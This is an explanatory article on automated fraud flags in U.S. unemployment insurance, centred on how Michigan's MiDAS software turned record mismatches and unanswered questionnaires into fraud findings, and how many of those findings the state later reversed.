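# Automated fraud flags in unemployment insurance and wrongful denials

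## What happens when an unemployment claim is flagged as fraud?

Unemployment insurance is a U.S. public program that temporarily replaces part of a worker's wages after a job ends through no fault of the worker. Congress sets broad requirements, mainly in the Social Security Act, and each state writes its own rules on who qualifies, how much they receive and for how long. The U.S. Department of Labor oversees the programs. There are 53 of them, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

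Employers pay for nearly all of unemployment insurance through payroll taxes. State taxes fund the benefits, and a smaller federal tax (at most $42 per worker a year) goes largely to administration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), the average benefit in fiscal year 2025 was $464 a week and the average claim lasted 15.4 weeks. Most states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks.

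States' estimated rate of improper payments has also been above 10% in 17 of the past 20 years. This rate combines overpayments and underpayments, and it includes honest mistakes by claimants (the people who apply for or receive benefits), employers and agencies, so it is not a fraud rate. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of the money paid out between April 2020 and May 2023, according to an Associated Press story in Winnipeg Free Press, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). Agencies have responded with software that automatically flags claims that may be improper. A flag gives the agency a reason to investigate, but it is not a legal decision.

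### One claim from application to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job in mid-February and applies online. The agency first checks whether she earned enough during a set recent period, using wage records her employers filed with the state. This is mostly arithmetic, which software handles easily.

The agency then considers why the job ended. A layoff qualifies, but quitting without good cause or being fired for misconduct usually does not. The agency asks the employer for its account, and if that differs from the claimant's, the case goes to an adjudicator, the agency employee who gathers facts and makes the formal decision, called a determination. The losing side can appeal it.

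A claimant who qualifies must certify, for each week she claims, that she was able to work, available for work and looking for it, and she must report any earnings. The state pays her based on those answers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 14-26* (2026) calls for states to make 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state, and to decide 60% of first-level appeals within 30 days. A claimant who wins on appeal may still have gone a month or more without benefits.

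In *California Department of Human Resources v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that states must pay unemployment benefits as soon as administratively feasible once the worker and employer have both had a chance to be heard. Agencies therefore face conflicting pressures to pay quickly and to take the time to check claims properly.

### Why honest records disagree

Claimants report their earnings week by week, while employers usually report each worker's total wages once a quarter. Suppose the warehouse worker earned $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of the year and nothing afterwards. Her employer correctly reports $6,000 for January to March. She claims benefits for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. A computer that compares the two records finds wages in a quarter for which she drew benefits. If it spreads the $6,000 evenly over 13 weeks, she appears to have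 earned about $462 in every week she reported zero.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, a set of questions and answers from January 2017, says that a state cannot use a quarterly earnings total to establish an overpayment for a given week, because the total does not show what the person earned in that week. The state must ask both the employer and the claimant. If one of them supplies earnings for a pay period but not for each week, the state must ask again before it may divide the sum over the weeks of that period, and it may do so only if the period is no longer than a month. It must also tell the claimant and let her rebut the figure.

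Quarterly wage records reach the agency after the work is over, so a mismatch can surface months later, when the claimant may have moved or may no longer remember which week she started a new job. The U.S. Department of Labor acknowledged this problem in its *FY 2027 National Priorities for the UI Program*, issued in September 2026, and asked states to consider collecting wage records at least monthly. New-hire registries are faster, but a hiring record does not show what someone earned in a particular week, or even whether she started the job.

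Disputes over why a job ended are harder, because there is often no record to consult. Employers have a stake in these disputes, since states set an employer's tax rate partly by how much its former workers draw in benefits. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labor department and its internal guidance for adjudicators. They found that files are routinely incomplete, because claimants don't know which facts matter legally and employers offer a conclusion ("misconduct") without the detail behind it. In one of their examples, a worker quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the going rate was $32 to $38. That looks like good cause, but under Colorado's guidance the adjudicator still needs to know whether the worker objected to the cut and whether it applied to everyone in the same class of job or only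 to this person. This kind of judgment takes years to acquire. The researchers repeat the remark of a California claims processor who still referred questions to senior colleagues because he had "only been here 17 years."

### What sets off a flag

Five kinds of flag account for most of what states now use. Each one has an ordinary innocent explanation.

| Flag | What triggers it | An innocent explanation |
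|---|---|---|
| Wage cross-match | Wage or new-hire records show work in a period for which the claimant drew benefits. | She earned the wages earlier in the same quarter, before she lost the job. |
| Identity check | The claimant's details or documents do not match a reference source. | She married and changed her name, and one database still has the old one. |
| Shared bank account or address | Several claims carry the same account, address, phone number or email. | A couple who lost jobs at the same plant use one bank account. |
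| Claims in several states | The same Social Security number appears on claims elsewhere. | A thief filed the other claim, and the flagged claimant is the victim. |
| Statistical risk score | A model adds up many features of a claim and the total passes a threshold. | She filed from a relative's computer with a new email address, as some fraudsters also do. |

Much of the matching runs through the Integrity Data Hub, a multistate system that the National Association of State Workforce Agencies (NASWA) maintains. The U.S. Treasury's *Do Not Pay Data Available to State Unemployment Insurance (UI) Agencies* lists agencies in all 50 states and three territories as participants. If a Social Security number on a new claim also appears on claims from two other states, the hub flags the claim and alerts the states involved, according to Route Fifty's *Data matching flags suspicious unemployment claims*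 (2021). NASWA's *Integrity Data Hub (IDH)* reports that by the end of 2025 the hub had run 278.3 million identity lookups and helped states prevent $5.1 billion in improper payments. It also specifies that states receive the matches "for review and investigation." Neither total shows how many honest claimants the hub flagged, which depends heavily on how rare fraud is among the claims checked.

When a claim is flagged as fraud, staff must review it by hand, and this review is the weak point in the process. *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) surveyed state agencies early in 2026 and got valid answers from 34. Most now use identity checks as a core part of the claims process, and many flag the majority of suspected fraud before paying anything. Several states warned that better detection delays legitimate claims when there aren't enough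 reviewers. Most states attributed the majority of fraud to "bad actors" such as identity thieves, but only a small portion of overpayments went to them. The rest presumably went to ordinary claimants, who may or may not have done anything wrong.

States will probably flag more claims. In June 2026 the Department threatened to withhold administrative funds from states that failed to act against fraud. In model standards announced in July, it asked states to screen every initial and continued claim, but also to consider a claim's eligibility as a whole, not one cross-match at a time.

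### Flag, hold, denial, fraud finding

A claimant whose payment fails to arrive may not know which of four quite different things has happened to her.

A flagged claim may not have been reviewed by a person yet. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) requires states to independently verify a cross-match before they cut off benefits. According to the Department's 2017 answers to questions about the letter, states must check with a different source, such as the employer or the claimant. Checking one database against another does not count.

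A hold stops payment while a flag is unresolved. The state often issues no formal decision with it, so the claimant has nothing to appeal. For someone already receiving benefits, federal rules require the state to make a determination or pay by the end of the week after the week in which it detected the issue. In the Department's example, a new-hire match on a Tuesday in week five of a claim gives the state until Friday of week six, ten days later. Until the state decides otherwise, it must presume that the claimant is still eligible. New claimants have less protection, because that presumption rests on an earlier finding of eligibility, which they don't have yet. The targets for first payments cover a state's whole caseload, so a state can meet them while some claims wait much longer.

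Holds can also start outside the agency, because banks run their own fraud analytics and sometimes return benefits to the state without explaining why. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 13-25* (2025) told states that a returned payment alone is not enough to find an overpayment or fraud. If the state finds nothing else suspicious, it must reissue the money by another route.

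The federal definition of a denial is broad and covers any determination that leaves a person worse off with respect to benefits, including a decision that she received money she was not entitled to. The claimant receives the denial in writing, with reasons and a right to appeal. If she ignores a proper request for information, the state may issue a denial and stop paying her until she responds. The state needs facts beyond her failure to respond to establish that earlier payments were wrong.

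To find fraud under the federal scheme, the state agency must establish both that the claimant was overpaid and that she knowingly misstated or hid facts to get the overpayment. The Department of Labor's position is that agency staff must decide the second part because it depends on credibility and intent. In 2017 the Department let software issue overpayment determinations, but not fraud findings, and only when the claimant has had proper notice and has not replied and the state already has enough information for the week in question. According to the case summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Michigan's MiDAS software made fraud findings automatically until August 2015. That was two months before the Department sent its letter on the subject, Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16, which it still lists as active.

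### What an honest overpayment costs, and what fraud costs

An overpayment is any benefit paid to someone who was not entitled to it, whoever was at fault. The National Employment Law Project's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Overpayments and Waivers Definitions* lists the three most common causes as agency errors about eligibility, workers mistakenly failing to report that they are back at work, and confusing job-search requirements. The group, which campaigns for workers, also says that many states label most overpayments fraud with little evidence of intent. It gives no count to support this claim, but it is not clear that states have a strong incentive to check for intent carefully. An honest mistake and deliberate fraud can also leave the same mismatch in the records.

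When an agency cannot find an identity thief, it may be unable to prove anyone's intent. Some state laws then require it to record the theft as a non-fraud overpayment. The person whose identity was stolen owes nothing.

A fraud finding can increase a claimant's debt and let the state take more of her future benefits to collect it. Six weeks of benefits at the $464 average come to $2,784. Under the California rules described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Overpayments*, a 2022 comparison of state laws, a claimant who was overpaid that amount because of an honest mistake owes the $2,784 but can ask the state to waive it. While she repays, she loses at most a quarter of any future weekly benefit (about $116). If the agency finds fraud, it adds a 30% penalty, bringing the debt to about $3,619, and takes all of any future weekly benefit until she has paid. No state may waive a fraud overpayment.

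Federal law sets the minimum penalty for fraud at 15% of the overpayment, and many states charge much more. In Michigan, the penalty for a first fraud finding was 100%, so the same six weeks of benefits would have left the claimant owing $5,568. Some states also disqualify the claimant from future benefits. Minnesota does so until the claimant has repaid everything, and Vermont can add a penalty week for each week of fraud. Most states can also prosecute, with maximum prison terms ranging from 30 days in Vermont to 20 years in Minnesota. States must also collect some non-fraud overpayments, including those from misreported earnings, out of federal tax refunds. Ten states and Puerto Rico had no provision for waiving an overpayment, even when the claimant was not at fault.

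## How did Michigan's system turn a record mismatch into a fraud finding?

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) moved its claims onto new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from a record mismatch to an intercepted tax refund without anyone at the agency evaluating the facts.

Most of the public record on how MiDAS worked comes from a lawsuit that five former claimants filed in March 2017 against the companies that helped build the system and people who worked for those companies or for the UIA. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from December 2020, has the fullest account of how a mismatch became a fraud finding. Judge David Lawson drew it from contracts, agency documents and sworn testimony. The case had not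 gone to trial, and the two sides still disagreed about some facts, including how much agency staff took part.

### From flag to questionnaire

Michigan claimants certified for benefits every two weeks, by phone or through a web account called MiWAM. Employers separately reported each worker's quarterly wages and the reason a job had ended. MiDAS compared these records and flagged a case as possible fraud if an employer had paid someone in the same quarter that she drew benefits. Taken literally, that rule covers nearly everyone who loses a job or finds one partway through a quarter, including the warehouse worker in the earlier example.

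Staff could also open a case, for instance when an employer mailed in an objection. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, drew benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer told the agency she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case.

Regardless of how a case began, MiDAS generated a questionnaire, Form 1713, the only step that staff could not do by hand. Claimants who had chosen paperless correspondence ("Go Green") got the form in their MiWAM accounts, and a generic email asked them to check the account without mentioning eligibility or fraud. Everyone else got a paper copy at the last address on file. The agency did not try to find out whether former claimants' addresses still worked. When letters came back as undeliverable, it did not update the system, which kept mailing the same addresses.

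The delay made this worse, because people who have gone back to work have little reason to log in to an unemployment account or tell the agency that they have moved. Cahoo's questionnaire arrived about ten months after her benefits ended. However, someone opened her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she testified that she might have seen the documents. Michelle Davison's case is a clearer example. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address in Flint that she had probably left by then, although she could not remember exactly when she moved. Another notice to that address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she called to give the agency a new address, a homeless shelter. The agency never sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 it issued a fraud finding.

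### What counted as proof of intent

Form 1713 had two questions. The first was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits she was not entitled to. The second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight possible answers. Four of these described ordinary mistakes, such as reporting net pay instead of gross, and the last was "Other". Any one of three answers to the second question produced a fraud finding, even if the claimant had answered no to the first.

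| Answer that led to a fraud finding | Who might choose it honestly |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Someone who was out of work, entitled to benefits and short of cash |
| "Someone else certified (reported) for me" | Someone who was ill, and whose husband entered her truthful answers by phone |
| "Someone else filed my claim for me" | A victim of identity theft |

The most troubling case is identity theft. If a thief had used a person's details to file a claim and she told the agency so, her answer would count as proof that she intended to commit fraud.

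Not answering the questionnaire also led to a fraud finding. Paperless claimants had 10 days to respond and claimants on paper had 14, after which the case defaulted to a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or hidden information. This was probably the main route to a fraud finding. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed a set of Michigan's cases in 2015 and reported that most of the intentional misrepresentation findings came from unanswered questionnaires.

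The district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from March 2021, reproduces the form's standard wording. Claimants who did not respond would get a determination "based on available information", and they would face penalties if the agency found that they had lied. The form did not explain that silence would itself lead to a fraud finding, or what the agency suspected the claimant of.

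MiDAS's rules were logic trees, fixed sets of if-then steps that lead from recorded answers to an outcome. The path ended in a fraud finding if the claimant chose answer 7 or if the deadline passed. MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone, and it assigned intent automatically to any case that reached the end of certain branches.

In the district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, also from December 2020, Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Two of the companies that had worked on the system, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, had argued that auto-adjudication (a determination made by software with no person weighing the facts) was a "myth", partly because the software used no artificial intelligence. Lawson replied that the software's sophistication made no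 difference, because the plaintiffs had complained about the rigid application of simple rules.

MiDAS usually issued its fraud determinations at night. In the case histories, "batch" beside a stage means that the software changed the status automatically. In the file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, "batch" entries show cases going from awaiting a decision to closed within several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Staff could also make fraud findings, but they used the same logic trees as the software.

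### The bill

After a default finding, MiDAS issued three documents. One was a notice of determination that gave the reason for the overpayment. Cahoo's gave the date she had supposedly quit her job and cited "other personal reasons". Another notice, with the same title and form number, contained the fraud finding. Cahoo's stated that her actions indicated she had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information, but gave no basis for that conclusion. The two notices did not refer to each other and often had different case numbers. The third document, sent with them, listed the overpayments and demanded payment.

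Michigan's penalties were then much heavier than the 100% listed in the Department of Labor's 2022 comparison of state laws. The penalty was double the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. Interest ran at 1% a month. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. The claimant in the earlier example, who owed $5,568 at the 100% rate, would have owed $13,920 under the rules MiDAS applied.

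The claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The agency could accept a later appeal for good cause, but the notices left this out. If she did not appeal in time, MiDAS issued a demand letter (Form 1088) for the overpayment, penalty and interest. If she still did not pay, it sent requests to the Internal Revenue Service and the state to intercept her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages.

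The plaintiffs alleged that the garnishment notices were also automatic. Debra Singleton, who ran the collection unit, said that MiDAS mailed monthly notices, set up payment plans and started the refund intercepts, but that her staff checked whether a claimant was behind on payments and wrote to the claimant before beginning a garnishment.

If a claimant missed every deadline, a debt could be ready for collection as little as 40 days after the questionnaire if she received notices electronically, or 44 days if she received them on paper. Many cases took longer. Cahoo's fraud finding came more than a year after her questionnaire.

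### Income spreading

The UIA asked employers to break down a claimant's quarterly earnings by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and assigned the result to each of the quarter's 13 weeks.

Suppose a cook is out of work for the first eight weeks of a quarter and then finds a job that pays $900 a week. She claims benefits only for those eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer correctly reports $4,500 in wages for the quarter. That averages about $346 a week over the quarter's 13 weeks.

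Spreading the correct quarterly total evenly makes every weekly figure wrong. MiDAS would show the cook earning $346 in each of the eight weeks for which she reported zero, so eight truthful reports look false and she appears to have hidden about $2,769. If she had worked only the last week of the quarter, the weekly figure would be only $69, but 12 reports would look false instead of eight. The formula is correct only for someone who earned the same amount in all 13 weeks, and that person was never out of work during the quarter.

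The cook's certifications are the only week-by-week evidence in this file. Michigan's system used income spreading to replace them with an average, and treated the difference as a sign that she had lied. The district court accepted this prorating as a way to investigate a possible overpayment, but under the Department of Labor's 2017 guidance, a quarterly total does not prove that one occurred.

The questionnaire should have caught these errors, because the cook could have explained when she started work. But the form did not tell her which weeks or employer the agency was asking about, and she might have been in the new job for months by the time it arrived. If she did not answer, the agency used the average as her earnings and treated her silence as proof of intent. It could then find that she had committed fraud without any facts about what she earned in those weeks or what she knew when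 she filed her reports.

In its statement on the 2017 settlement of an earlier lawsuit over the system, Michigan committed the UIA to making sure it could use employers' wage records to attribute wages to a particular week.

### Khadija Cole's 13 weeks

Khadija Cole, another of the five plaintiffs, received benefits from March 1 to June 28, 2014, and chose to correspond by email. The agency opened two fraud cases against her, one over vacation pay for a single week in March. The other was over wages for the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28, which are exactly the weeks in the year's second quarter.

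MiDAS issued the questionnaire about wages on February 12, 2015. Cole did not respond, and the fraud finding followed on February 26. She insists she never received any email, questionnaire or determination and first learned of the matter from a bill in the summer of 2016. According to the agency's records, someone often logged in to her account, both before the first questionnaire and after the last finding.

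The agency's notice listed her wages as $733.45 for each of the 13 weeks, which is what a formula would produce by dividing a quarterly total of $9,534.85 evenly. In its list of overpayments, the agency charged her $362 for each week, or $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

These two sums come to $23,530, but the court's opinion of December 21, 2020, gives the total as $24,530, which is $1,000 more. The vacation pay case does not explain the difference, because the opinion lists the final assessment as $4,950 in overpayments and $19,346 in penalties, or $24,296 altogether. Either the agency or the court probably made an arithmetic error.

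The 13 identical figures alone do not establish income spreading, because a worker on a fixed weekly wage would have them too. However, the district court found evidence in the record that the agency had flagged Cole's claim because of what it called an "arbitrary income spreading policy".

Cole also admitted fraud in March 2017, in a settlement with the UIA during her bankruptcy. She agreed that she owed $21,569.83, and in return the agency would treat the debt as settled once she had paid $7,523.83. Someone who had done nothing wrong might well have taken that offer, so the admission weakens her case less than it might seem to. It remains unclear what she earned in each of those weeks, and MiDAS had no way to determine this.

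### Who designed what

The UIA set the policy and wrote the logic trees. Clayton Tierney, who led the modernization project for the agency, testified that the UIA alone controlled what the logic trees did. Three companies also worked on the project.

The first firm involved was CSG, a Chicago consultancy. It signed a contract around the start of 2010 to run the office that would oversee the project, and it helped the state write the request for proposals that invited companies to bid. According to the district court, this document already required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It also called for automatic determinations when a claimant or employer did not respond to a questionnaire. The default finding was therefore part of the specification from the beginning.

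CSG also advised the UIA to prorate earnings when the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible information. According to the court, the finished system prorated earnings whenever the employer had not itemized the wages. CSG wanted the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw such findings as too punitive. It suggested cutting back the answers on the old questionnaire that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the option that the overpayment was a mistake. It also wanted the agency to stress that a fraud finding was possible even if the claimant never replied.

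Examiners who hesitated to find fraud may have been doing their jobs properly. A fraud finding required them to judge the claimant's state of mind, and under the state's penalty rules it could multiply her debt by five. The court record does not show how many real frauds they let through.

Some of CSG's other advice would have made the system safer. CSG recommended that the form have a title making clear that it was about fraud, a statement in bold that the employer had supplied enough information to find an overpayment, and the amounts at stake. The UIA adopted none of these changes, and its new form dropped the facts about the accusation that the old one had included. CSG also proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions, with an examiner reviewing each one. Even this plan favored the software's recommendation, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject it but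 not to accept it.

FAST, a Colorado software company, signed its contract in August 2011. It adapted a product it already sold, configured "almost all aspects" of MiDAS and trained the agency's staff. The contract also made FAST responsible for the templates of the system's letters and forms, but witnesses disagreed about who wrote the text. Shemin Blundell, a UIA manager, testified that no one from the companies had any part in the wording. Tierney and another UIA witness, Susan Easton, testified that FAST employees sat on the team that developed the forms. In March 2021 the court left that question, and the liability of both companies, for trial.

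SAS Institute, a North Carolina software company, joined the project in December 2012. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* (2018), SAS was to supply separate fraud-detection software that would analyze data from the state's data warehouse and feed the results into MiDAS. The court's later account of the process, from cross-match to garnishment, describes no role for the SAS software.

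At least one official objected to the rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had directed the UIA until 2011 and later ran its policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the fraud logic trees. He thought a fraud finding needed "competent material and substantial evidence". He said his advice went "unheeded", but the record does not make clear which director received it.

Sharon Moffet-Massey became director in April 2014, when the benefits side of MiDAS was already running. In August 2015, she ordered the agency to stop automatic fraud findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. It was treating problems such as late filing or a missing work registration as fraud, when they normally raise only the question of whether the agency has overpaid someone.

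### Old claims and lost records

MiDAS searched past claims as well as new ones. State law at the time gave the agency six years to issue a fraud determination (the limit is now three), and the system went back through the whole period, so it could reach claims from 2007 onward. According to *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a Detroit Free Press story reposted by InsuranceNewsNet, a lawyer for the state confirmed in court that the search covered "the Great Recession period", when Michigan had an unusually large number of claims.

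Out-of-date addresses and faded memories were a bigger problem with these old claims than with recent ones, and the agency's own files also had gaps. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017) reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation into the conversion of data from a 30-year-old mainframe to the $47 million MiDAS. The newspaper obtained two progress reports that CSG had written for the agency. In May 2014, CSG warned that for earned-income cases from the old system, "source documentation is often no longer available to support the issue". By September, old-system cases made up a third of the agency's workload. CSG still mostly praised MiDAS for its efficiency.

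Administrative law judges were seeing the consequences by the spring of 2014. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013 and told the agency, which denied him benefits because he had quit. After the switch to MiDAS, the agency also accused him of fraud. At his hearing, the agency's representative confirmed that his report was accurate and conceded that he had committed no fraud. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The newspaper inferred that nobody who had looked at his report could have found fraud, which seems right.

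In another case, Gregory Saltzman's old claim expired in October 2013 and he opened a new one, but he failed to register for work, which claimants must do to qualify. The agency paid him anyway until February 2014, then accused him of fraud. An agency examiner told the judge that the system had somehow missed the problem in the transition between claims. The judge threw out the fraud finding and wrote that the evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter", since nobody improves their chances of getting benefits by failing to register. Saltzman may well have been overpaid, because he was not yet eligible for the money, but there was no sign that he intended to commit fraud.

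It is hard to tell how many false findings came from missing data. State officials would neither confirm nor deny that the conversion had gone wrong. Complete records would not have fixed the logic trees or income spreading, and the cook's records in the example above are complete. The lost records probably added errors to a process that would have made many without them. They also made some errors harder to correct on appeal. In 2015, a supervising judge returned one denial-of-benefits case to the agency because the original decision was in the old system and no one could re-create it for a hearing.

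MiDAS could also miss new documents. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the agency, and the fax went into a separate document store called FileNet. MiDAS could not read what staff scanned into FileNet, so his information never entered the fraud case. The system treated silence as proof of intent, so it could find fraud even when a claimant had replied. In January 2015 an administrative law judge reversed the fraud finding against Gazza.

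## How often was the Michigan system wrong?

When the UIA reviewed the MiDAS-era fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, it withdrew about 70% of them, including 85% of those the software had made alone. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the computer-made findings. These are not error rates for the whole system, because nobody rechecked the claims that MiDAS did not flag.

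### Appeals

The earliest figures cover claimants who had appealed. In August 2015 the UIA took back about 8,500 cases awaiting backlogged administrative law judges and gave them to its own staff. By late September the staff had reviewed 7,328 of them and upheld 582 (about 8%) as fraud, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

Michigan's Auditor General, who audits state agencies, examined the software in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). The Auditor General found that judges affirmed 8% of the computer's fraud findings on appeal, reversed or dismissed 64%, and sent 22% back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. They presumably modified the remaining 6%. Judges sided with the agency more often in appeals that did not involve fraud,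 at 21%, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*.

The 8% can't be assumed to hold for everyone MiDAS accused. People who appeal know about the accusation and are probably more likely than others to have a good answer to it. Hearings also bring out facts that the agency did not have. In addition, a judge who sends a case back has not decided whether the claimant committed fraud, and a dismissal may not settle the question either. The Michigan AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, overlooked these problems in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, which subtracts 8% from 100% and concludes that the computer had falsely convicted innocent workers 92% of the time.

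### The 93% and the 70%

In 2016 Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, pressed the state to recheck the findings that people had not appealed. The UIA spent about seven months on a review overseen by the U.S. Department of Labor, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced 53,633 fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%.

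News reports often described the 53,633 as cases that the system had "flagged". Levin used the more accurate term "fraud determinations" for those still awaiting review. A high error rate is much worse in a determination than in a flag. According to Associated Press (2017), the 93% applied only to cases that the computer had decided by itself. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others.

The agency turned to that second group in 2017. By May it had reviewed 14,454 of the 28,000 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of those reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

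*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017) reports the final count for 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved, or about 34,200. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, or about 9,900.

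Together that makes about 44,100 reversals. MIRS News Service, which covers Michigan politics, gave the exact number as 43,928. Rounded percentages would explain the small difference. Either number is about 70% of the total, which matches the figure in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

The reversal rate for computer-only findings fell from 93% to 85%. If all the cases from the 2016 review are among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed only about 74% of the remaining 17,800. A random sample would not have left a gap that large. Either the first batch contained weaker cases than the rest or the reviewers became stricter about reversals. The UIA did not explain how it chose the first batch.

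The totals also don't fit together well. The agency was working with 53,633 cases at the end of 2016 and "roughly 50,000" in May 2017, but its August report covered 62,784 plus 4,955 that had been through appeals. Levin had been citing more than 60,000 since spring 2016. The group with staff involvement shrank from about 28,000 to 22,589, while the computer-only group grew. The agency probably added cases and reclassified others.

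Old claims do not seem to explain the increase. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, thought the findings on claims from 2007 to 2013 were in addition to the 50,000. A UIA spokesman said the total already included them because MiDAS had made them between 2013 and 2015, according to a Detroit Free Press story carried by InsuranceNewsNet. The overall reversal rate of 70% does not depend on how the agency sorted the cases, but the 85% and the 44% do.

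### Cases and people

The claim that Michigan falsely accused 20,000 people goes back to the 20,965 cases reversed in 2016. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reported "at least 20,000 cases" and noted that it was unclear whether some claimants had more than one. Within weeks the number was circulating as a count of people.

The figure of 40,000 people comes from early 2017, when the agency said that its roughly 50,000 cases involved about 40,000 people. That count included everyone in the review, even those whose fraud findings the agency later upheld. By August the agency had raised its count to 49,910 people, again warning that one person could have several cases.

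The agency did not publish the number of people it cleared, but its other figures imply that between 31,054 and 43,928 people had at least one finding withdrawn. The upper limit is the total number of reversals. The lower limit comes from the 18,856 findings the agency left in place. Anyone who got no reversal must have at least one of those findings, so at most 18,856 of the 49,910 people got no reversal. The lower limit assumes that the 49,910 people are the ones behind the 62,784 unappealed cases, as MIRS News Service reported. If the number also includes people whose cases went through appeals, the lower limit falls to about 26,000.

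On either reading, more than 20,000 people were wrongly accused. The true number could be close to 40,000, although the agency never gave that figure as a count of people it had wrongly accused.

### What a reversal meant

A reversal withdrew the fraud finding and the penalty but did not always cancel the underlying debt. Terri Sims of Kalamazoo had collected $6,800 in benefits when MiDAS flagged her for fraud and the agency billed her for about $27,000. In 2015 staff reviewed her case and decided she had not committed fraud. The agency still sought repayment of the $6,800 because it disputed her reason for leaving her job, and she had to appeal again.

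According to the UIA's August 2017 report, in most reversed cases the person had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks she claimed. The cook in the earlier example would belong to this second group.

The agency did not say how many cases fell into each group. Its May 2017 statement has the only published breakdown, which covers the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement.

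| Reason for the reversal | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file | 7.5% | 515 |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% | 345 |
| The hearing system sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

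Because averaging no longer counted as proof, the agency reversed the findings in the first row unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often didn't supply them, and in those cases nobody established what the claimant had earned in the weeks at issue. Some of these people had probably been overpaid while others had not, so the 5% in the fourth row doesn't show that nearly everyone else had been overpaid.

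This does not contradict the agency's statement that most people with reversals had been overpaid. The 6,872 cases were less than a sixth of all reversals, and the agency may have had better evidence for the rest. The statement may well be true, but the agency published no breakdown of the 34,200 reversals of computer-only findings, so outsiders could not check it. The agency also had an interest in describing its mistakes as errors about intent.

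Clayton Tierney, who had led the MiDAS project, testified that he and Stephen Geskey had looked into an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraudulent and "did not find that to be the case", according to the district court's March 2021 summary-judgment opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency's own account of the reversals makes this hard to accept. If most of the 44,000 reversals (the figure may count people or cases) involved an honest overpayment, the agency had labeled a very large number of honest overpayments as fraud.

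In some cases it is unclear whether the fraud finding was wrong. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit against the contractors, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, December 2020), the UIA reconsidered her case after the Department of Labor's review and mailed her a new decision in October 2016, but the letter came back as undeliverable. In April 2017, during her bankruptcy, she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, less than the $9,355 the agency said it had overpaid her. As with Khadija Cole's settlement, it is hard to know how much weight to give an admission made on those terms.

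### Which readings of "93% wrong" are fair?

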